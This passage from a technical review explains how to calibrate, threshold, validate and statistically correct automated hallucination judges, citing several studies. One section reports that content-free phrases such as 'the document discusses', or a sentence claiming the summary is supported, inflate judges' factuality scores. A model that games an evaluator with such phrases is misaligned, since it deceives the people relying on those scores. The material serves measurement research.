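Here $n_k$ of the $N$ claims fall in band $k$, $\bar{s}_k$ is their average score, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the share supported. Each band needs a fair number of labels, because with 50 claims in a band and 80% of them supported, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

The hypothetical judge fails this test. It gives 110 claims scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and 90 of them (82%) are supported. Every score in that band is below 0.8, so the scores are too low.

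With a calibrated judge, the costs determine the threshold directly, without any tuning. Passing a claim is the cheaper choice when

$$s \ge \frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa}+C_{fr}}$$

If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold should be 0.8, provided the scores match observed frequencies. For the invented judge, 0.5 works better than 0.8, because its weighted errors total 165 units at 0.5 and 175 at 0.8. A team can correct the scores by fitting a curve that converts them into observed frequencies. A curve that always rises keeps the claims in the same order, so it fixes the scale but not a bad ranking.

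Calibration and ranking are separate properties, though people do confuse them. Agarwal compared judges on 22 datasets by AUC, which measures ranking, and described this as evaluating their calibration. Dividing all of a judge's scores by ten would leave its AUC unchanged, but the judge would then reject every claim at a threshold of 0.5. A judge that gave all 1,000 claims a score of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated if 900 of them were true, but its scores couldn't be used to separate true claims from false ones.

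### Why a threshold fails on new text

A judge calibrated on one collection can be badly calibrated on another simply because the share of supported text has changed. Suppose that share goes from $p$ to $p'$, while supported claims still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do unsupported ones. The odds that a claim with score $s$ is supported become

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}$$

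If a judge is calibrated on data where half the claims are supported, a score of 0.8 means a claim has an 80% chance of being supported, or odds of 4 to 1. The same score means a 97% chance (36 to 1) when 90% of claims are supported, and about a 31% chance when only 10% are. The share varies widely in real data, with unsupported text making up 8% to 76% of Agarwal's datasets.

*HalluScan* (2026) tuned thresholds in one domain, applied them in others, and averaged the results over six detection methods. It measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of hallucinations caught. Hallucinations appeared in 186 of 200 answers to scientific questions and 5 of 200 answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains but only 0.06 on commonsense questions.

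Neither number is much evidence of how well the judges work. Flagging every answer, without any judge, would give an F1 of 0.96 on scientific answers and 0.05 on commonsense ones. *HalluScan* attributes the pattern mostly to this difference in base rates.

*Grounding Probes* found a similar drop between generators. At a threshold of 0.5, its probe had an F1 of 0.763 over all six generators, but about 0.40 on the two that hallucinated in around 10% of their answers. The paper concludes that anyone with a different base rate must set their own threshold. Some of that drop would happen even if the judge worked equally well on every generator. A judge that catches 75% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 15% of supported ones has an F1 of 0.76 when 40% of answers are unsupported, and 0.48 when 10% are. A new threshold may recover some, but not all, of the loss.

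Changing the generator does little harm if everything else stays the same. *HalluPeer* trained detectors on hallucinations one model had inserted into peer reviews, then tested them on hallucinations inserted by two other models. On one of its three tasks, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The researchers used the same error categories and procedure for every model, so this was an easier test than switching to a generator that makes its own kinds of errors at its own rate.

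Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that ranks unsupported answers above supported ones. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on individual neurons in one domain and tested them in others, and some pairs of domains gave results below chance. The paper recommends collecting new labels and retraining the detector for each domain.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a limit on the error rate, without assuming that the judge is calibrated or even good. To limit false acceptances, a team collects $n$ claims that annotators labelled unsupported and ranks them by the judge's score. It then passes a new claim only if its score is above the $r$-th highest in that list. If a new unsupported claim comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. So, ignoring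 ties,

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsupported}) = \frac{r}{n+1}$$

With 99 labelled claims and the fifth-highest score as the threshold, the judge would pass 5% of unsupported claims on average.

Unless it rejects everything, this method can't guarantee a limit stricter than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of known errors. It therefore needs many known errors, which are rare in a good model's output. With the five hallucinated commonsense answers in *HalluScan*, for example, the lowest possible limit would be about 17%.

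The same counting works for whole answers. For each labelled answer, the team records the highest score among its unsupported claims. It then sets the threshold above, say, 90% of those scores, with a small allowance for sample size, and deletes from each new answer every claim that scores at or below it. At least 90% of new answers should then contain no unsupported claims.

A poor judge can satisfy these guarantees by rejecting nearly everything. The 5% limit applies to the share of unsupported claims that pass, which can differ widely from the share of passed claims that are unsupported. At the threshold of 0.8 in the invented example, the false-accept rate is 10%, but only about 1% of the passed claims are unsupported. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims were supported, the same judge would pass 85 supported claims and 90 unsupported ones, so just over half of the passed claims would be unsupported.

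The guarantee also requires new claims to resemble the labelled ones. A new generator can break that condition, and so can training a model on the judge's scores, because training changes the claims the model writes.

### Leaving the middle band to people

A team can accept the judge's verdict on claims with high or low scores and send the claims in between to annotators. In the invented example, annotators would read the 110 claims (11% of the total) that score between 0.5 and 0.8, of which 20 are unsupported. If they label all of these correctly, 55 wrong labels remain, compared with 75 for a single threshold of 0.5 and 145 for a single threshold of 0.8.

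The reported error rate, however, becomes less accurate. The team now counts 135 claims as unsupported, or 13.5%, compared with 11.5% without annotators and a true rate of 10%. The annotators corrected 20 of the 30 false acceptances but none of the 45 false rejections, which all score below 0.5, so the two kinds of error now offset each other less. To get an accurate rate, people also have to check a random sample of the claims that the judge scored with high confidence, and use it to correct the total.

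Sending the middle band to annotators also helps less when a judge rarely gives middling scores, as *MiniCheck* says of most judges. The annotators then review few cases, and most of the mistakes are among the confident verdicts they don't see. A team that sent its annotators only summaries scoring between 0.2 and 0.8 would have rejected the summary of David Lipton's speech unread, even though annotators had labelled it faithful.

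## Where the judge's labels differ from human labels

Choosing a good threshold can't fix a judge that applies a different criterion from the annotators. This mismatch happens easily in question answering, where most benchmarks supply a short reference answer, often a name or a date. A judge that compares a model's answer with that reference tests whether the answer is faithful to the reference, while the people running the benchmark usually want to know whether the answer is true.

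### The wrong criterion

If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris", a judge of factual correctness and a strict judge of faithfulness both accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon". Both also reject "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is wrong. They disagree about "Paris, on the Seine", which is true but adds a detail that isn't in the reference. The factual correctness judge accepts it, while the faithfulness judge labels it a hallucination.

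Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answer 300 questions drawn from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (where an answer requires combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting Wikipedia and other public sources when the reference didn't settle a claim. Any false detail made an answer count as hallucinated, which left 499 correct answers and 401 hallucinated ones.

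The entailment classifier in the study was the downloadable TRUE model, with the reference as the premise, the model's answer as the hypothesis and a threshold of 0.5. The researchers compared its labels with the annotator's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the annotator and the classifier agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its label counts but assigned the labels at random. On the Llama answers, the annotator flagged 134 of 300 as hallucinated and the classifier flagged 288. They agreed on 48%, but would have agreed on 45% by chance, so kappa was only 0.05. It was 0.03 on the Gemma answers and 0.05 on the Mistral ones.

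Nearly all the classifier's errors were false rejections. It rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers and passed 6 of the 401 hallucinated ones.

Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value for all three generators, raised kappa to only 0.22 to 0.40. The researchers picked that threshold on the same labels they used to score it, which inflates the classifier's scores. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap with the reference, did better on average when they tuned it the same way (0.43 against 0.33).

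True additions may not explain all of these rejections. The premise contained only the reference answer, not the question, and the word "Paris" does not strictly imply "The capital of France is Paris." A correct answer could therefore be rejected even if it added nothing.

Prompted judges made the same mistake when their instructions called for it. Valjakka and colleagues gave each of seven judges two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and ruled out outside knowledge. The correctness prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details, and explicitly excluded correct details missing from the reference. In the table, kappa is the average over the three generators, and each arrow runs from the faithfulness prompt to the correctness prompt.

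| Judge | Kappa | False rejections (of 499) | False acceptances (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

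With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B, while Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28. The prompt told both models to reject whatever the reference didn't support, and GPT-5.4 arguably did so, so the gap doesn't show that Opus is the better judge. The study doesn't identify why the two models differ. Anyone choosing a judge can't rely on a stronger model to make up for a badly worded criterion.

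Small judges had a different problem. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B stopped rejecting correct answers but passed 260 of the 401 hallucinated ones. It had gotten all six cases right in a simple test of the rule, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a judge will apply the rule to real answers.

The correctness prompt was also longer and contained a decision tree, which might have accounted for the gain. To check, the researchers wrote a long version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. Over the 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the long one, compared with 0.71 with the short correctness prompt and 0.74 with the long one. So nearly all of the gain came from the definition.

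In another test, deleting the elaborations from answers and judging them again for faithfulness reduced the share of correct answers that failed from 52.9% to 23.2%. This is good evidence that true additions cause many, but not all, of the false rejections.

Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that strict faithfulness is often the right criterion for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. Judges still make systematic errors on these tasks.

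### Paraphrase, copying and empty phrases

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-evaluated five factuality metrics on 11 datasets covering summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and question answering. The metrics disagreed with one another and often misestimated the accuracy of the systems being evaluated. They were biased against heavily paraphrased outputs. They were also biased against outputs that draw on distant parts of the source, which is unsurprising for judges that read a source in chunks.

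A lower score doesn't always mean a text has become less faithful. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether an applicant's name changes how language models summarize a resume, used MiniCheck to compare summary sentences with the resume. When only the name changed, scores shifted very little for the first sentence of a summary and more for the second and third, but most stayed above 0.5. Nghiem and colleagues treat these shifts as changes in the classifier's confidence, not necessarily as hallucinations.

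A judge's flags can include many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 284 of 606 flagged instances were true hallucinations and 235 were verifier errors. The rest came from differences between sources or versions. About two-thirds of the true hallucinations were near misses, such as a changed numerical cutoff or a recommendation made stronger or weaker. Near misses make the verifier's task hard because it has to flag a single changed number but not a complete rewording.

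An audit that covers only flagged text misses any errors the judge passed. In *Factored Verification* (2023), which checked summaries of academic papers, researchers reviewed GPT-4's verdicts on about a hundred claims. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. All the errors they found were therefore false rejections, though a sample that small may have missed some false acceptances.

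One likely reason for the bias against paraphrase is that judges partly measure copying. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested FactCC and DAE on summaries from 16 systems that people had scored for faithfulness. They also computed each summary's density, the average length of the passages it copies from the article. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human scores and 0.59 with density. DAE's scores correlated at 0.38 and 0.76, respectively.

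Copying makes a summary more likely to be faithful, so a judge that scores copying higher can do reasonably well on a benchmark. Copying density alone matched the human scores about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC did. All three give lower scores to faithful summaries that paraphrase.

FactCC and DAE are older judges. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) also tested newer ones, including AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Every judge was worse at ranking the summaries that this classifier got confidently wrong. The test is a little unfair, because summaries that people mislabelled would also tend to fall in that group.

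Their next test, which is more convincing, used summaries that annotators had found inconsistent with the source, each paired with a minimally corrected version. A good judge should score the corrected version higher and ignore a harmless rewording. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after the corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval (another trained judge) often lowered their scores when a rewording added "not" without changing the meaning, for example by changing what someone "mistakenly believed" to what they "did not realize".

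Adding a random sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary also raised most judges' scores, often by at least as much as correcting the error did. The added sentence is true to the source, but the original error is still there.

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with text that has no factual content. They looked for two-word phrases that were unusually common in the top fifth of summaries by each judge's score, and built the fragment "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote a full sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

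On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the actual summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. The increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller ones.

Individual cases could be far worse. One summary gave a date for the PlayStation 4's release in the UK, and AlignScore rated it 0.33. With a sentence asserting that the summary was supported, it scored 0.76, which would take it over a threshold of 0.5. MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" went from 0.005 to 0.49 with the addition of "The document discusses". (The researchers describe both examples as cherry-picked.)

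Odd scores are to be expected if such phrases are unlike anything the judges saw in training. Ramprasad and Wallace accept this as a limitation but reply that people use these judges on arbitrary text. Their reply seems right to the extent that users can't control what a judge will have to score.

GPT-4o-mini was the most robust judge in these tests, and the empty phrases had little effect on it. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source agreed with the facts, it ranked an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the source was altered to contradict the facts, so that a true summary was unsupported, the rate was 3.1%. Such errors are still rare, but they could matter for fiction or for news that postdates the judge's training.

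### When errors reverse a ranking

Errors that occur at the same rate for every system mostly blur the comparison between systems. If the judge passes a share $a$ of supported outputs and a share $b$ of unsupported ones, the pass rates of two systems with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ by

$$m_1 - m_2 = (a - b)(p_1 - p_2)$$

Suppose the judge passes a fraction $a$ = 85% of the outputs that humans label factual and $b$ = 15% of those they label nonfactual, whichever system wrote them. A true gap of 5 percentage points between two systems then shrinks to 3.5 in the judge's pass rates. On a few hundred outputs, chance could easily put the worse system ahead, but a larger sample would eventually correct that, because the better system has the higher expected pass rate as long as $a$ is greater than $b$.

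The equation fails when $a$ and $b$ depend on how a system writes. For example, one system might paraphrase its source and produce supported outputs 90% of the time, while another copies long passages and does so 85% of the time. If the judge passes 80% of the first system's supported outputs and 10% of its unsupported ones, that system's pass rate is 73%. If the corresponding figures for the second system are 95% and 30%, its pass rate is about 85%. The worse system then scores 12 points higher, and scoring more outputs would make the pass rates more precise without correcting the ranking.

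In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama-3-8B as the judge with the correctness prompt reversed the order of all three generators.

| Generator | Hallucination rate, human annotator | Hallucination rate, Llama-3-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 12.7% |

The judge passed 76% of Mistral's hallucinated answers but only 51% of Gemma's, so it ranked Mistral, the least accurate generator, first. Llama was judging its own answers in the middle row, but that doesn't affect the reversed order of Gemma and Mistral. The entailment classifier did far worse against the annotator's labels but ranked the generators correctly. This may well have been partly luck, because it flagged 286, 288 and 289 answers out of 300, reducing a 13-point gap between the best and worst generators to one point.

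The judges that Durmus and colleagues studied failed on the comparisons that mattered most. Over all pairs of summarizers, FactCC and DAE picked the more faithful one about 79% and 80% of the time, and density did so 81% of the time. The researchers then looked only at summarizers that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 and that copied relatively little, which included the best abstractive systems of the time. On these, FactCC and DAE were both right about 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

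To fix this, they trained a judge that could not rely on copying. One part of the model learned to predict a summary's density, and training changed the shared layers to make that prediction fail. The new judge ranked 59% of the difficult pairs correctly, compared with 28% for a version of FactCC on the same base model. Removing the dependence on copying helped most where copying had misled the judge, which supports the diagnosis. But a judge that ranks only 59% of the difficult pairs correctly is a poor basis for choosing between two good systems.

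Errors that cancel out in the overall hallucination rate still matter to anyone who uses the labels individually. With a third, longer prompt, GPT-5-nano produced exactly the same hallucination rate for Llama-3-8B as the annotator did, but it mislabelled 48 of the 300 answers, 24 in each direction.

### Detectors scored on proxy labels

Developers usually test hallucination detectors against labels that a proxy judge assigns automatically to show which answers were hallucinated. A detector has no access to the reference answer, so it has to find errors from other signs, such as a model's hidden states or how much its answers vary when it answers the same question several times. The detector scores well if it agrees with the proxy labels, including the wrong ones. This is a second form of circularity, and it can arise even when nobody trains a language model on the judge's scores.

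Valjakka and colleagues list the labelling rules in several well-known detector papers. One paper counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is above 0.3, while others use 0.5. Some also measure semantic similarity or have GPT-4 decide whether the answer means the same as the reference. None of these rules explicitly requires evidence beyond the reference.

ROUGE-L is a fixed formula, but it shows clearly how a proxy label can turn into a test of length. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. In its usual form it combines the share of the answer that this sequence covers with the share of the reference it covers, using the harmonic mean. If the reference is one word and an $n$-word answer contains it, the score is

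$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{n} \times 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets a ROUGE-L score of 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" gets 2/7, or about 0.29, and fails at thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, no answer longer than three words can be marked correct against this reference. The ROUGE-L thresholds that best matched the human labels were only 0.03 to 0.07, and the lowest was for Mistral-7B, whose answers were longer.

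A made-up example shows how this affects a detector's score. Of 1,000 answers, half are short and half are long, and 30% of each half are hallucinated. The judge that supplies the labels flags 90% of the hallucinated answers, 10% of the correct short ones and 80% of the correct long ones. (GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt rejected 98% of Mistral's correct answers, so 80% is not extreme.) The example compares two detectors, one that flags every long answer and one that is always right.

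| Detector | Balanced accuracy, human labels | Balanced accuracy, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every long answer | 50% | 75% |
| Flags exactly the hallucinated answers | 100% | 69% |

By the judge's labels, counting words beats a perfect detector. A developer who kept whichever method scored best would throw the perfect one away.

Training on proxy labels makes this worse, because a detector that has learned the judge's biases then scores higher when the same judge labels the test set. This problem could affect the probes that Salehmohamed and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B's labels, since no human labelled their test answers either.

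It is less clear how often this has misled researchers. Valjakka and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Janiak and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues, for the finding that automatic metrics that match human judgments poorly can overstate progress or rank methods in the wrong order.

Their own results suggest that moving from ROUGE-L to a good prompted judge would reduce the length problem without removing it. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Disagreement rose steadily with length for all seven judges. A judge validated on short answers therefore needs another check before it labels long ones. Long answers may be harder to label, so the extra disagreement doesn't by itself show that the judges favour one label there. Valjakka and colleagues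 recommend validating every automatic label source on a small human-labelled set, with annotators who apply the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure.

### How closely people agree

Human annotators also disagree with each other, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers and differed from the first on 29, for a kappa of 0.81. On TruthfulQA alone, kappa was 0.69. The study treats the first annotator's labels as correct, so when a judge was right and that annotator was wrong, the disagreement counts as the judge's error.

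On complete answers to short factual questions, a good judge with the right criterion agrees with the first annotator about as well as another person does. The experiment's length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text. On the other 642, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the correctness prompt. The second annotator's kappa on complete answers was 0.83, with a margin of error that easily includes all three judges' kappas.

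On some tasks, even crude labels are reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident hallucinations, used string matching against the expected answers to mark answers wrong. Two annotators reread 500 of the answers marked wrong and confirmed 493. The other 7 were borderline, such as "Woodstock" for Winston Churchill's birthplace, where the expected answer was Blenheim Palace. False alarms were therefore rare, but the annotators read only answers marked wrong, so the audit doesn't measure how many errors the matching missed.

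The judges compare less well with people on answers that had been cut off. On these, the second annotator's kappa fell to 0.75, while the kappas of the three best judges fell to between 0.53 and 0.58.

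## Correcting a measured factuality rate with a small human sample

A team can get an accurate factuality rate from an imperfect judge by measuring its mistakes. Annotators label a small sample of outputs, and the team uses those labels to correct the judge's pass rate on the rest. The corrected rate estimates what the annotators would have found if they had read every output, so errors in their labels also affect it.

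### Working backwards from the pass rate

If $p$ is the true rate, and $a$ and $b$ are again the shares of supported and unsupported outputs that the judge passes, its pass rate is

$$m = pa + (1-p)b$$

Subtracting $b$ from both sides gives $m - b = p(a-b)$, so the true rate is

$$p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one of their examples, the judge passes 90% of supported outputs and 30% of unsupported ones. Such a judge passes 60% of a system's outputs if half are supported, and 84% if 90% are supported. Its errors cancel only when the true rate is 75%, so the uncorrected rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

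The formula requires $a$ to be larger than $b$. If a judge guesses, the two are equal, so its pass rate is the same whatever the true rate, and the formula divides by zero. A judge slightly better than guessing isn't much more useful, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. The entailment classifier that Valjakka and colleagues tested passed 6.2% of correct answers and 1.5% of hallucinated ones. With those rates, a one-point error in the measured pass rate becomes a 21-point error in the corrected factuality rate.

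Both rates also have to hold for the outputs that the team is measuring, which is much harder to guarantee.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* tested a far better judge, GPT-5-mini, on 2,000 TruthfulQA samples with human labels and published results for 1,853 of them. GPT-5-mini passed 897 of the 980 correct answers, so $a$ is 91.5%, and 4 of the 873 incorrect ones, so $b$ is 0.46%. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased.

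Suppose GPT-5-mini passes 80% of a new system's answers. (The 80% is invented.) Then

$$p = \frac{0.80 - 0.0046}{0.915 - 0.0046} \approx 0.87$$

The true rate is about 87%, and nearly all of the correction comes from correct answers that GPT-5-mini rejects.

The corrected rate of 87% is uncertain because the researchers dropped 147 answers that GPT-5-mini first rejected, then accepted when asked again and told to rely on its own knowledge. A team that runs only the first check would count all 147 as rejections. If annotators had labelled all of them correct, the true-accept rate would be 79.6% and the corrected rate would be just above 100%, which is impossible. If annotators had labelled all of them incorrect, the corrected rate would stay at 87%. A team can run both checks and drop the same kind of answer, but then the corrected rate applies only to the remaining answers.

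The researchers also used GPT-5-mini to label long answers, for which they had no reference answers. They say that the 95.3% overall agreement on TruthfulQA does not establish that those labels are accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the pass rate without estimating $a$ and $b$. The team averages the proxy labels over a large set of outputs. It then adds the average difference between gold and proxy labels on a random sample that annotators have read:

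$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the proxy label and $y$ the gold label, each 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported". The judge alone labels $N$ outputs, and both the judge and the annotators label another $n$.

For example, suppose a system has written 10,200 answers. Annotators read a random 200, and the judge accepts 80% of the other 10,000. On the 200, the judge and the annotators both accept 152 answers and both reject 28. The judge rejects 16 that the annotators accept and accepts 4 that they reject. It therefore accepts $16 - 4 = 12$ fewer answers than the annotators, or 6% of the sample, so the corrected factuality rate is estimated at 80% plus 6 points, or 86%.

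The annotators' labels alone would have given 84%. But the judge passed 78% of the sample and 80% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly worse than average, so PPI adjusts the estimate upward.

The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N} + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the differences between gold and proxy labels, 0.096 in this case. The margin is 4.4 points either way. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so having the judge score another million answers would hardly help.

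A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(m - m_n)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that annotators accepted, and $m_n$ is the judge's pass rate on the same sample. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the annotators' and is about 0.6 in the example.

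| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 80.0% | ±0.8 |
| Annotators' 200 labels alone | 84.0% | ±5.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 86.6% | ±5.4 |
| PPI | 86.0% | ±4.4 |
| PPI++ | 85.2% | ±3.7 |

The uncorrected pass rate has by far the smallest margin because the usual formula allows for sampling error but treats the judge as perfect. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores, for a similar reason. High agreement with human raters didn't make such tests safe in his simulations, and for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is plausibly because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

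In this example, Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse than ignoring the judge. It estimates $b$ from only 32 unsupported answers and then divides by $a-b$, which enlarges any error.

### When the judge adds little

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that the two are equally precise only when the judge is perfect. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. Both results assume that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the whole set.

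They checked this in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. When the judge was right 60% of the time on each kind of output, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++'s. Rogan–Gladen's estimates were also noticeably biased with only 20 labels.

How much a judge helps under PPI++ depends on the squared correlation between its labels and the annotators':

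$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

If the judge has scored a very large set, $n$ human labels give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels would without a judge. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.48, so the 200 labels give the same precision as about 380 would without a judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2.

The table gives the number of human labels needed when the true rate is 85%.

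| 95% margin (points) | Annotators alone | With a judge, $\rho^2 = 0.2$ | With a judge, $\rho^2 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 196 | 157 | 98 |
| ±2 | 1,225 | 980 | 612 |
| ±1 | 4,898 | 3,918 | 2,449 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, with or without a judge. A decent judge can halve the number of labels needed for a given margin, but 200 labels will still be too few for a margin of one percentage point.

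The same judge can be useful for a weak system and nearly useless for a strong one. With GPT-5-mini's error rates on TruthfulQA, $\rho^2$ is 0.83 if half of the answers are correct, 0.57 if 87% are, and 0.18 if 98% are. In the last case, GPT-5-mini would reject about 10% of the answers, and four out of five rejections would be wrong. This is a problem because a team with a very accurate system needs especially small margins of error to detect further improvement.

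Very small samples cause problems for every correction method. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and even that minimum is low. At a true rate of 85%, a sample of 15 would contain about two unsupported outputs, too few to estimate how often the judge misses them. The weight in PPI++ also becomes unstable when estimated from so few labels, and Arawjo proposes an adjustment to stabilize it.

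Tests on real judges have been discouraging so far, though they concern preference and not factuality. Chen and colleagues corrected the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 using 41 to 49 votes per comparison from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The votes alone would have given intervals of at most 23 to 26 points by the ordinary formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing. This is to be expected, because $\rho^2$ for these judges was roughly between 0.02 and 0.21.

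Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone. If half of the outputs are correct, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs must be right about 85% of the time. If 90% are correct, it must be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

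### Which outputs to label

Annotators should read a random sample of the outputs whose rate the team will report. Teams often have human labels only for the outputs the judge flagged, and correcting the rate with those alone can give a nonsensical result. In the invented example, the judge rejected 44 of the 200 answers and the annotators accepted 16 of those 44. The average difference between human and judge labels on flagged answers is therefore 36 points, and adding it to the 80% pass rate gives an impossible 116%.

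A team may still label more of the flagged outputs, provided it knows each output's chance of selection and gives more weight to those less likely to be selected. Using the labels so far to decide what to label next is riskier. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on judge correction assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier labels, although newer versions of PPI relax this assumption.

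The team also needs labels that it didn't use to choose the judge's prompt or threshold, since the judge will look better on the examples used for those choices than on new text. Arawjo observes that judging tools rarely separate the two sets of labels.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when labels are reused from an older system. Suppose $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 10%, and annotators labelled outputs from a system with a true rate of 50%. The judge's errors cancel on that system, so the average difference between its labels and the annotators' is zero. If a new system has a true rate of 80%, the judge passes 74% of its outputs. PPI with the old labels makes no correction and gives 74%, while Rogan–Gladen gives $(0.74-0.10)/0.80$, which is the correct 80%.

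Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. But the advantage exists only if $a$ and $b$ stay the same across systems, and they differed across the three generators that Llama-3-8B judged in the study by Valjakka and colleagues.

### Comparing two systems

If a team corrects two systems' pass rates with the same $a$ and $b$, it divides the gap between them by $a-b$. With a judge that is better than guessing but imperfect, $a-b$ lies between 0 and 1, so the correction widens the gap but keeps the same system ahead, even if the raw pass rates put the wrong one there.

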